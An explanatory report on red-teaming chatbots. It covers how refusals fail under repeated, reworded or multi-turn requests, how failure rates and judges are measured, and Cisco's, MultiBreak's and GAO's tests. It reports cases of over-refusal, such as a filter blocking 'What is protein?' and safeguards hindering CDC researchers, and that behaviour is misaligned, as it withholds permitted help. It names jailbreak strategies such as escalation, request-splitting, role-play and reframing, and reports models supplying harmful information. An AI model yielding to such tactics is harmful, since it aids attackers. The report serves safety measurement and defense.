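# How Chatbot Refusals Fail Under Repeated and Reworded Requests, and How Companies Report and Act on the Results

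## What red teaming measures and how a refusal fails

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program that replies to written requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI are among the best known. The companies that make them set rules about what they must not help with, such as making weapons, writing malicious software or encouraging self-harm, and train them to answer such requests with a refusal, a reply that declines to help.

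Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it break its rules. The name comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. Companies, governments and academics all red team chatbots, and they keep finding that a chatbot will often answer a request it has just refused if the tester repeats or rewords it. It is hard to say how often, because the figure depends on what counts as one attempt and on who decides whether a reply broke the rules, and either choice can change it several-fold.

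### How an assistant comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece and draws one. The developer first trains the network on a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not teach it to refuse reliably. It learns that in later training, when the developer shows it examples of good replies, has people or other models compare replies, and adjusts the network towards the preferred ones.

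Written rules guide those preferences. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains its models towards a document it calls a constitution, and it uses crowd workers to choose between replies and to attack the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards at release.)

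Training only changes how likely the program is to give each response. It doesn't give the program a list of forbidden things to look up. Training also pushes the program towards two goals that can conflict, being helpful and being harmless. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a study of refusals under pressure, draws on earlier research to argue that a well-chosen request can exploit this conflict.

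So developers add safeguards around the trained model. One that doesn't require changing the model is the system prompt, a set of instructions the company places before every conversation. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the replies were harmless. On the consumer site claude.ai, with the system prompt in place, 99.53% were harmless. The failure rate fell from about 5.3% to about 0.5%.

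Another layer consists of filters, which are separate classifiers that read the model's input or output. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how filters screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of 5.1, for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering before the model saw it. Flagged prompts sent through the API, the interface that software developers use, were refused outright. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts instead, so a tester who doesn't check the logs may attribute one model's answers to another.

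The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes and technology for Congress. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) lists much the same defences (human feedback, filtering of instructions, separate AI to detect attacks) and concludes that no current system is immune to misuse, because generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

### What a red team does

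A red team tries to get an assistant to provide something it should not. When the assistant refuses, the tester reads the refusal, changes approach and tries again. The tester may be an employee, an outside contractor or another AI model. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests.

A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed list of requests that every model receives in the same form, usually as a single-turn test, which scores the reply to one isolated message. This makes models easy to compare, but nobody reacts when a model refuses. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may withstand them and still fail against a new one. A benchmark also covers only harms that somebody has already defined, which *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich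 and colleagues, 2025) gives as a reason to keep red teaming and benchmarking separate.

Observing ordinary users shows how often failures happen in practice. Most people never try to get round a refusal, so a red team's 20% success rate does not mean that one user in five will see forbidden content. One good example is enough to show that a failure can happen. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of finding an existence proof. They distinguish it from red teaming meant to produce a rate, which requires a defined set of attempts and a consistent way of scoring them.

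### Repetition, reframing and erosion

The simplest way to get past a refusal is to repeat the request. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, repeating each request 20 times per model. The runs varied the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how freely the model picks less likely words. An AI judge labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 runs.

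That overstates the danger somewhat, since a move from refusal to a hedged partial answer also counts as a change, and some of the changes were only inconsistent verdicts from the judge. Instability also varied widely by type of request. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larger commercial models may well be more stable.

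Reframing means asking for the same forbidden thing under a different description or stated purpose. In a small experiment by Owiredu-Ashley, an attacking model pursued five forbidden goals against each of three leading models of early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2), for up to ten rounds per conversation. The models failed in four of the 15 conversations, three times on the first message, which presented the request as academic or professional work. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused, the attacker gave the request a new purpose, and GPT-5.2 complied in its next reply. When the models kept refusing, their refusals tended to get firmer in later rounds. Each model faced each goal only once, so the percentages mean little, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that persistence broke the refusal.

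Strictly speaking, erosion happens only when an earlier part of the conversation makes a later request succeed. GAO describes attackers who move towards harmful content in small, harmless-looking steps. Anthropic's reviewers noted that Mythos 5.1 "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", though they did not find the pattern widespread.

To show erosion, a tester has to send the final message on its own in a fresh conversation, several times. If the assistant refuses it there but complies at the end of the long conversation, the history made the difference. Without that check, nobody can tell whether the history or the rewording caused the failure. GPT-5.2's second reply, for example, might have been just as compliant if the reworded request had come first. The two failures also need different remedies, because training a model to keep refusing in long conversations does little about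 a reworded request that works immediately.

People who have a copy of a model's parameters can also retrain it until it stops refusing, which is a different problem from these.

### Counting failures

The main number reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant gives what its rules forbid. An attempt can mean one reply, one conversation or everything one tester tries. Suppose ten testers each hold ten conversations of ten turns, a turn being one user message and its reply, for a total of 1,000 replies. Three of the testers get five forbidden replies between them, each in a different conversation. A company could truthfully publish an attack success rate of 0.5% by reply, 5% by conversation or 30% by tester.

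Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, run without a system prompt, show a similar gap. 99.30% of Fable 5.1's replies to single risky messages were harmless. In the multi-turn test, which scores a whole conversation, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases, plus or minus 14 points. The two tests used different material and scoring, so the gap does not measure erosion, but it does show that a single-turn score can be a poor guide to how a model behaves over a conversation.

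Allowing many tries has an effect that simple probability can describe. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a refusal has a 1% chance of failing on each independent attempt (*p* = 1%), the chance that it fails at least once is 9.6% over ten attempts and 63.4% over a hundred, so someone willing to ask a hundred times is more likely than not to get past it.

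Studies that ignore this compare unlike things. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 replies per request in which to find a success, while the rival had one. They also took 160 requests that other researchers had labelled harmful and put them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. With 50 tries each at a very high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The original researchers had reported 31% with a single try, using a somewhat different judge. Plain repetition came close to the best purpose-built method in that earlier study, at 88%. (Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful. One asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.)

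But real attempts are not independent, mainly because requests differ in difficulty, so the formula can mislead. If 99 of 100 requests never succeed and one always does, the average success rate is 1%. After a hundred tries at each request, the share that has succeeded is still 1%, not the 63.4% the formula gives. Putting the average success rate into the formula overstates the result whenever requests vary in difficulty.

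A test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, shows how large the error can be. The test concerns hijacked agents rather than refusals, but the arithmetic is the same. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and 9.26% of all tries succeeded. If each try had the same independent chance of success, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in every scenario, but it never succeeded in nine of them. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 0.3% of tries succeeded. Under the same assumption, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 18 scenarios, but it did so in only seven.

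In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each request its own success probability and assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then roughly 1 − *C* × *N*^−α, where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so this share rises slowly. Using 100 tries per request, their best method predicted the share at 1,000 tries with an average error of about two percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive baseline. They also found that an attack method with a lower success rate on one try could have the higher rate by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries may not hold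 over repeated tries.

Even this model treats repeated tries at one request as independent, but a human tester's tries aren't, because the tester learns from each refusal. Within a single conversation, the assistant also reads its own earlier refusals, which may or may not make it more likely to refuse again. And a company may suspend the account before the hundredth attempt.

### Who decides that a reply broke the rules

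Every failure rate depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply broke the rules. Judges usually work from a written scale. Owiredu-Ashley's runs from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for complete, usable content, and a conversation counts as a failure when the median score from three AI judges reaches 4. Most of the judges' disagreements were between 1 and 2, which has little effect on whether a conversation counts as a failure. Mixed replies are harder to score. In many of Fable 5.1's recorded failures, the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, often while discouraging the user. Anthropic deliberately used strict scoring, which counted these replies as failures when a looser scale would not have.

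Judges both miss violations and flag harmless replies. When violations are rare, most of these errors are false alarms. Suppose an assistant breaks the rules in 1% of replies, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless replies. The measured violation rate will be 0.9 × 1% plus 0.05 × 99%, or about 5.9%. Repeating requests makes this worse because each extra reply is another chance for a false alarm.

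*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this happening in practice. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of four other judges. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack that relied on very many tries looked the most successful but was the least successful after correction for false alarms. The sample deliberately leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so "coin flip" is too harsh a description of judges in general. The finding that false alarms inflate reported success rates is more solid.

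Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight AI judges the same 900 replies and the same instructions. The share they marked as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Small judges tended to label harmful answers "evasive", particularly when the content was presented as a story or a historical account. On a second set of 900 replies, one of these judges found no compliant answers, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time because most replies were obvious refusals. High overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge can spot compliant answers. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many replies each judge put under each label, which adds no expense.

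*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

### The cost of refusing too much

An assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, is also a failure, and it hinders people doing legitimate work, such as biologists and network security staff.

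Anthropic also tests its models on requests that involve sensitive subjects but are fine to answer. Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests without a system prompt and 0.34% of them on claude.ai. The claude.ai instructions that removed most of the harmful replies also seem to have added a few wrongful refusals, which looks worthwhile given the reduction in harmful replies.

Those tests left out the filters, where false alarms have been more visible. In June 2026, Fable 5's filters switched a user to the weaker model for asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% that August to reduce such false alarms, while still barring work in areas like virology and toxicology.

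To measure wrongful blocks in cybersecurity, Anthropic sampled real traffic from older models, had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many the new filters would stop. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic deliberately accepted more wrongful blocks than with Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 had become better at hacking and the filters were not yet precise enough to separate attackers from defenders.

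## Do refusals weaken as a conversation goes on? Cisco's tests and controlled experiments

Most public safety benchmarks score one reply to one message, including HarmBench, which covers 510 harmful behaviours, and AILuminate, which has more than 43,000 prompts. The networking company Cisco has tested models with isolated requests and also with an automated attacker that reads each reply and tries again. The automated attacker usually causes far more failures, and some news coverage has taken this to mean that refusals weaken as a conversation goes on. Desmarais writes in the Euronews article *Most safety precautions for AI tools can be bypassed* that AI systems "forget" their safety measures the longer a user speaks to them.

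A chatbot processes the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, and whatever training taught it to refuse is still in its parameters, so it doesn't literally forget its rules. But an attacker who can hold a conversation gets more tries than one who can't, and can see how the model refused and choose better wording. These advantages would raise the success rate even if the model's refusals didn't weaken during the conversation.

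Cisco also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells a security product called AI Defense and used part of it to run its 2025 tests. In the 2025 paper's disclaimer, Cisco says the findings are meant to highlight risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions". This interest is a reason to look closely at how Cisco got its numbers, though not to discard them.

### Eight open-weight models, November 2025

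*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 hostile prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private database, with no follow-up. For the multi-turn test, the researchers defined 96 harmful aims, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation, and had the attacker pursue each with five strategies: escalating gradually, splitting a request into innocuous pieces, giving the model a role to play, using ambiguous language, and reframing the request after a refusal. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

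GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, acted as the attacker and also judged whether each attack had worked. Cisco presents this as a way to keep the assessment objective. Using the same judge throughout does keep the scoring uniform, but a weak judge will repeat its mistakes, and the paper reports no comparison with human judges.

| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
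| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The averages are 13.11% for single messages and 64.21% for conversations. The increase ranges from 1.7 to 8.5 times by the paper's own figures, though the paper describes it as twofold to tenfold. The OpenAI model tested was a small open-weight release, not the one that runs ChatGPT, so Desmarais wasn't quite right to describe the models as those behind popular chatbots.

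It's unclear what the multi-turn percentages count. Chang and colleagues say they held 499 conversations across all the models, which would be about 62 per model, or 12 per model for each strategy. Yet they report a 94.78% success rate for one strategy against Mistral Large-2, and no whole number of successes out of fewer than 115 attempts gives that percentage. The rates may count something smaller than a conversation, as those in Cisco's next report do.

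Cisco attributes the differences between models to the companies' priorities. Meta tells developers that they are in charge of tailoring safety to their own use, Mistral states that its model has no moderation mechanisms, and Google stresses safety testing. The researchers based this explanation on the companies' documents and did not test it. It also fits the results rather poorly, because Google's Gemma 3 1B had the smallest gap but an above-average single-turn rate, which is odd for a model with supposedly stronger safeguards. Gemma is also by far the smallest of the eight models, so it may struggle to follow a long conversation or to write anything useful enough for a judge to count as a success.

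### Fifteen commercial models, May 2026

Cisco then tested closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations.

| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
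| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |

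The other six models (four versions of Claude and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) had multi-turn rates between 12% and 17%. All the Claude models had single-turn rates below 4%.

Amazon's three models did much better in conversation than on single messages. This would count against the idea that long conversations generally weaken refusals if the two tests were otherwise alike, but they weren't. Cisco's single-turn test was already hard because it included prompts that Cisco knew to be effective. Single-turn attacks succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn test covered other categories, such as murder and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The gap between a model's two scores therefore reflects differences in requests and tricks as well as the effect of conversation. Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than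 causal.

The comparison between the two Grok entries is cleaner because the model and tests were the same and only the reasoning setting changed. This setting makes the model work through a problem in writing before it replies. Turning it on cut the single-turn rate by about 30% and the multi-turn rate by about 51%. A customer who turned it off to save time or money would be using a much less safe product, quite possibly without knowing it.

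The multi-turn rates are calculated per attack, and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If each model got an equal share, Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations and failed 52 times. Those failures could all have occurred in about 11% of the conversations or been spread over as many as 54%. With 466 attacks, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about three points, or more if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. The ranking among the eight models below 17% therefore means little, but the gap between them and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

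The report reuses success labels from an earlier stage of Cisco's work. It does not state who judged the attacks, and it treats the mix of human and automated review as out of scope. Cisco also tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a consumer product would add. Anthropic's tests, described earlier, found that a system prompt alone could remove about nine in ten harmful replies to single messages, so attack success rates for finished products may well be lower.

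### Biological weapons within five turns, July 2026

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* summarises that story and says in its headline that success rates "hit 88%".

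The 88% is almost certainly not a rate for biology. The article gives a range of 8% to 88% across 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The May report also covered 15 models from those companies, and its multi-turn rates ran from 7.89% to 88.30% over all subjects. The 88.30% was for Grok with reasoning off, which is not among the three chatbots named in the biology test. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, another summary of the Journal's story, mentions the five turns but gives no success rate.

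Without the 88% figure, the biology test shows only that steering worked on three leading chatbots, not how often. Neither summary specifies the number of failed attempts, who or what judged the answers, or whether the answers Cisco got would have helped anyone build a weapon. The last omission matters a great deal because an answer about biology can sound alarming and still contain nothing that isn't in a textbook.

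Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. Taken literally, this is little more than a matter of probability, since even a small chance of success on each try adds up over many tries.

### How much would extra tries explain?

The formula for repeated attempts gives a rough estimate of how much of Cisco's gap could arise without any weakening. The average single-turn success rate for attacks on the open-weight models was 13.11%. If a conversation simply gave the attacker several independent tries at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 50% with five tries, 63% with seven and 75% with ten. Cisco's conversations averaged five to ten turns, and the average multi-turn success rate was 64%.

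The same calculation is passably accurate for individual models. Assuming seven tries each, it predicts an average of 59% across the eight open-weight models. It comes within about ten points of the observed rate for Mistral, DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-OSS, but is 15 to 25 points too low for Llama, Phi-4 and Qwen, and much too high for Gemma (69% predicted, 26% observed). Among the commercial models, it predicts 75% for Gemini 3 Pro (73% observed) and 18% for GPT-5.4 (25% observed).

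This is only a rough check. Attackers don't ask for the forbidden thing in every turn, particularly when they start with harmless questions, and the number of tries behind each success is a guess because it's unclear what Cisco counted. The formula also normally overstates success, since requests differ in difficulty. So when a model's attack success rate matches or exceeds the prediction, the attacker was probably doing something more effective than repeating single prompts. That seems likely for Qwen. For most of the other models, Cisco's figures are roughly what one would expect from persistence alone.

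Conley and Chang also cite an experiment by Singhania and colleagues, who found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one. This increase is much smaller than the ninefold one Cisco measured for GPT-5.4, which again suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on how the test is designed.

### The same aim in one message and in several

A fairer comparison would pursue the same harmful aim in a single message and in a conversation. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 10,389 scripted conversations, each with two to six user messages, covering 2,665 distinct aims.

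The researchers built the collection in rounds. A language model trained to write scripts produced them, and the researchers ran them against several target models, with automated judges scoring the replies. They kept the scripts that worked reliably. If a script worked on only some targets, another model rewrote it to be tried again. The researchers discarded the rest. They then trained the attacking model on the successful scripts before the next round, so it kept improving.

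For comparison, Song and colleagues used a separate attack generator to write a single message for each of the aims behind these conversations. The conversations succeeded more often than the single messages, and the gap widened with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8% (presumably percentage points).

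The scripts are fixed in advance, so the gap can't come from the attacker reading the model's replies and adjusting. It can't come from restarting either, because the comparison allowed only one run of each script.

However, the researchers had filtered the scripts for success, but apparently not the single messages. If they had also written thousands of single messages, discarded the failures and trained a better generator on the rest, single messages would have done better too. Choosing the five categories with the lowest single-turn rates also adds bias, because some of those rates will be low partly by chance and will rise on any new test. The six messages of a script might also work just as well if the attacker pasted them into one long message, in which case the advantage would come from the extra material and not from the back-and-forth.

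The success rates depend heavily on which judge scores the replies. Against one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the scripts succeeded 83.3% of the time according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and 26.6% of the time according to GPT-4o-mini. Two newer judges gave 73.5% and 43.9%. When people checked a sample of this model's replies, they agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of them and with the GPT judge on only 13%. But Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. The judges' success rates were much closer for GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, at 74.8% and 80.4%.

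Restarting the conversation also helped the attacker. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the success rate against the small DeepSeek model rose from 26.6% with one run of each script to 77.9% with up to ten, although ten runs also give the judge ten chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful attack. A good part of the danger, even in multi-turn attacks, therefore comes from repeated attempts, which a developer can't fix by making the model more consistent within a single conversation.

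*MultiBreak* supports the view that a conversation can succeed where a single message fails, and probably that this happens often. It doesn't establish how large the difference is, or that the model's refusals weakened during the conversation.

### Fifteen conversations in which most refusals held

By contrast, Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, ADVERSA, found little sign that refusals weaken as a conversation goes on. Three of the four failures in its 15 conversations came on the first message, and only GPT-5.2 complied after first refusing.

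The contrast is sharper when failures are counted per reply. The first messages produced three failures in 15 replies (20%), while the later rounds produced one in roughly 97 (1%). This is partly a selection effect, because each conversation stopped at the first failure, so the later rounds included only combinations of model and request that had not failed on the first message. For the same reason, the experiment did not test how the three combinations that failed on the first message would respond to sustained pressure.

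In the conversations that survived, though, the judges' scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2, the refusing end of the five-point scale, by rounds six to ten. Selection can't explain that change within conversations. If pressure steadily weakened refusals, the scores should have risen gradually.

One possible reason is that the attacker got worse. Owiredu-Ashley had built it by retraining an open Meta model on hostile requests, because ordinary models often refuse to attack. GPT-4, for example, had refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. In preliminary runs of up to 30 rounds, the attacker lost track of its task after about 15 rounds and started copying the friendly tone of its target. By rounds 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for thoughtful insights. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten rounds and instructed the attacker not to do this, which helped.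 But the attacker still refused to attack three times, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A skilled human who stayed on task might have done better in the later rounds.

Even a sample this small can rule out some claims. Twelve conversations got past the first message without a failure, and one of those later failed. If persistence after a refusal worked 64% of the time, Cisco's average for open-weight models, the chance of one success or none in 12 would be about 1 in 10,000. Refusals in these three models evidently don't collapse that readily, at least against this attacker. But if persistence worked 25% of the time, about Cisco's rate for GPT-5.4, one success or none would still occur about 16% of the time. For one success in 12, a standard 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 38%.

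ADVERSA and Cisco's 2026 report therefore conflict less than they seem to, since both are consistent with leading models that usually keep refusing under pressure but sometimes comply. ADVERSA provides no evidence that the danger is negligible, and its sample is too small to rank the models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of five conversations, and the other two models each failed in one of five. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but didn't have the money to run them.

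### What the earlier turns might do

None of these experiments includes a test of the final message on its own in a fresh conversation, which would isolate the effect of the earlier turns. Earlier turns might still matter for several plausible reasons, and there is some indirect evidence for each.

One possible explanation is that developers teach models to refuse mostly with short exchanges, and that this training may be less effective in long conversations, which look unlike anything in it. OpenAI's acknowledgment that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations is consistent with this. The most direct illustration is ADVERSA's attacker model, which lost focus in long conversations. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to its having been trained only on single messages. The example shows that a model can lose a trained habit over many turns, but that model was trained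 to attack, so it doesn't show that refusals weaken in the same way. Developers rarely publish how long their training conversations are, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation.

Another possibility is that the model accepts a harmless description of the task and keeps applying it to later requests. A language model writes whatever is likely to follow the text so far. If its own earlier replies treat the user as a teacher preparing an exercise, it is likely to treat the next request as part of that exercise, and a sudden refusal becomes less likely. Cisco's results by strategy fit this to some extent. In the 2026 test, giving the model a role to play had the highest average success rate, at 29.89%, against 20.04% for gradual escalation. In 2025, reframing after a refusal was the most effective of the five strategies against Phi-4, GPT-OSS and Gemma, which were among the more resistant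 models, and the least effective against Mistral, Llama and Qwen. That may be because the strategy can only be used after a refusal, and the less resistant models didn't refuse often enough. But these figures don't show whether a model complied because of the description it had accepted or because of how the last request was worded. This explanation also can't account for ADVERSA's three first-message failures, since there was no earlier turn.

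An attacker can also split a request across several turns so that no single message asks for anything forbidden. The refusal doesn't weaken in this case, because nothing triggers it. In Cisco's 2025 test, this strategy succeeded in 95.00% of attempts against Mistral and 91.33% against Llama, the highest rate of any strategy for each model, and in 41.58% against GPT-OSS and 25.51% against Gemma. But it usually beat the other strategies by only a few points, so it can't be the main reason attacks succeed more often in conversations than in single messages.

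Grok's reasoning setting may have helped because a model that works through the conversation before replying is more likely to detect what a series of harmless-looking questions adds up to. Reasoning did help more in conversations than on single messages, which fits this explanation, but Cisco didn't test it, and reasoning could help in other ways.

Over many turns, an assistant might also drift from its persona, the helpful and careful character that training gives it, towards one that suits the conversation. ADVERSA's attacker drifted this way, from hostility to politeness. There is less evidence that assistants do the same. Cisco's role-play attacks aren't evidence of drift, because they openly assign the model a new character.

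In all of these, earlier text shapes later replies, which can also help the defender. Four refusals in a conversation make a fifth more likely for the same reason that four helpful answers make another more likely. This would explain why ADVERSA's refusals got firmer. It would also suggest that gradual attacks work best when they avoid provoking any refusal, and that attackers who open with a blunt demand make their task harder. So far this is a guess that fits both sets of results.

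### Detectors that read the whole conversation

If the problem lies in how messages combine, a filter that checks each message separately will miss it, and so will a judge in an experiment who does the same. ADVERSA's judges saw only the current reply, so they could have passed a conversation in which a model revealed something harmful in pieces, none of which looked serious alone. That would make the measured failure rate too low.

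The obvious remedy is a detector that reads the whole conversation. Cisco recommends such "context-aware guardrails" and sells products in the same market. Both of its reports measured models without this protection, so they are evidence of a problem but not of how well the remedy works.

Song and colleagues tried two defences designed for multi-turn attacks. NBF-LLM follows how a dialogue develops and tries to block queries that would make it harmful. X-Boundary changes the model itself so that it separates harmful requests from harmless ones more sharply. Both reduced the overall success rate of the *MultiBreak* scripts, but unevenly, and protection against several categories of harm remained poor. A defence could therefore lower the overall rate while doing very little in one category, so a company deciding whether to rely on it would need the results by category.

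These scripts also couldn't adapt to the defence, so the results probably make it look stronger than it is. Chang and colleagues cite a paper by Nasr and colleagues that examined 12 defences. Fixed attacks often had success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A detector that stops every script in a collection may therefore fail quickly once someone starts probing it.

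Detectors can also interrupt legitimate users, and the risk can grow with the length of the conversation. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless message in 200, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 22% of harmless 50-message conversations at least once. A detector that reads the whole conversation could make fewer mistakes, because context can show that a worrying question has an innocent purpose, but it could make more if one early message leads it to treat everything afterwards as suspect. Biologists are especially likely to be affected, since their ordinary work involves long runs of questions about dangerous organisms. According to Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

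## The US Government Accountability Office's covert test of four chatbots

The attackers in those experiments were programs, and Cisco's targets lacked the system prompts and filters of a finished product. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested four finished products by hand (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies. All four refused at first, but in less than 12 hours each supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), a report dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November.

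Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold a hearing on AI safety early in the new Congress. GAO usually recommends fixes to agencies in its reports, but this one has no recommendations because the products belong to private companies, according to an interview with Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, summarised in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Walsh also described a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to publish the report, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026).

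### Four platforms, two scenarios and a time limit

GAO chose the four platforms using an April 2026 survey and web-traffic data on American use. Its experts picked two scenarios, an explosive attack meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

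The investigators assigned scenarios to platforms at random, so they couldn't give a platform they distrusted the scenario it seemed most likely to fail. The results still don't allow a fair comparison between platforms, because GAO didn't test any platform on both scenarios. GAO labelled the platforms A to D and didn't publish which was which.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, describes the procedure. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started on free plans and bought subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok when they needed to send more messages. A test would end when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

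This limit matters because a tester with unlimited time will probably succeed eventually, so a success would not show how hard the safeguards were to beat. The limit gave platforms a chance to pass, but all of them failed in less than half the time allowed. Hours are a rough measure, though, because one tester may send far more messages in an hour than another. GAO also cautions that the time needed varies with the topic and the user's experience.

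The investigators began with prewritten prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the US standards agency), the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each follow-up on the platform's previous answers, and this worked on all four. A benchmark made up of only the prewritten prompts would have given every platform a perfect score. This is unsurprising, because developers can read the same published sources and train their models to resist the prompts in them.

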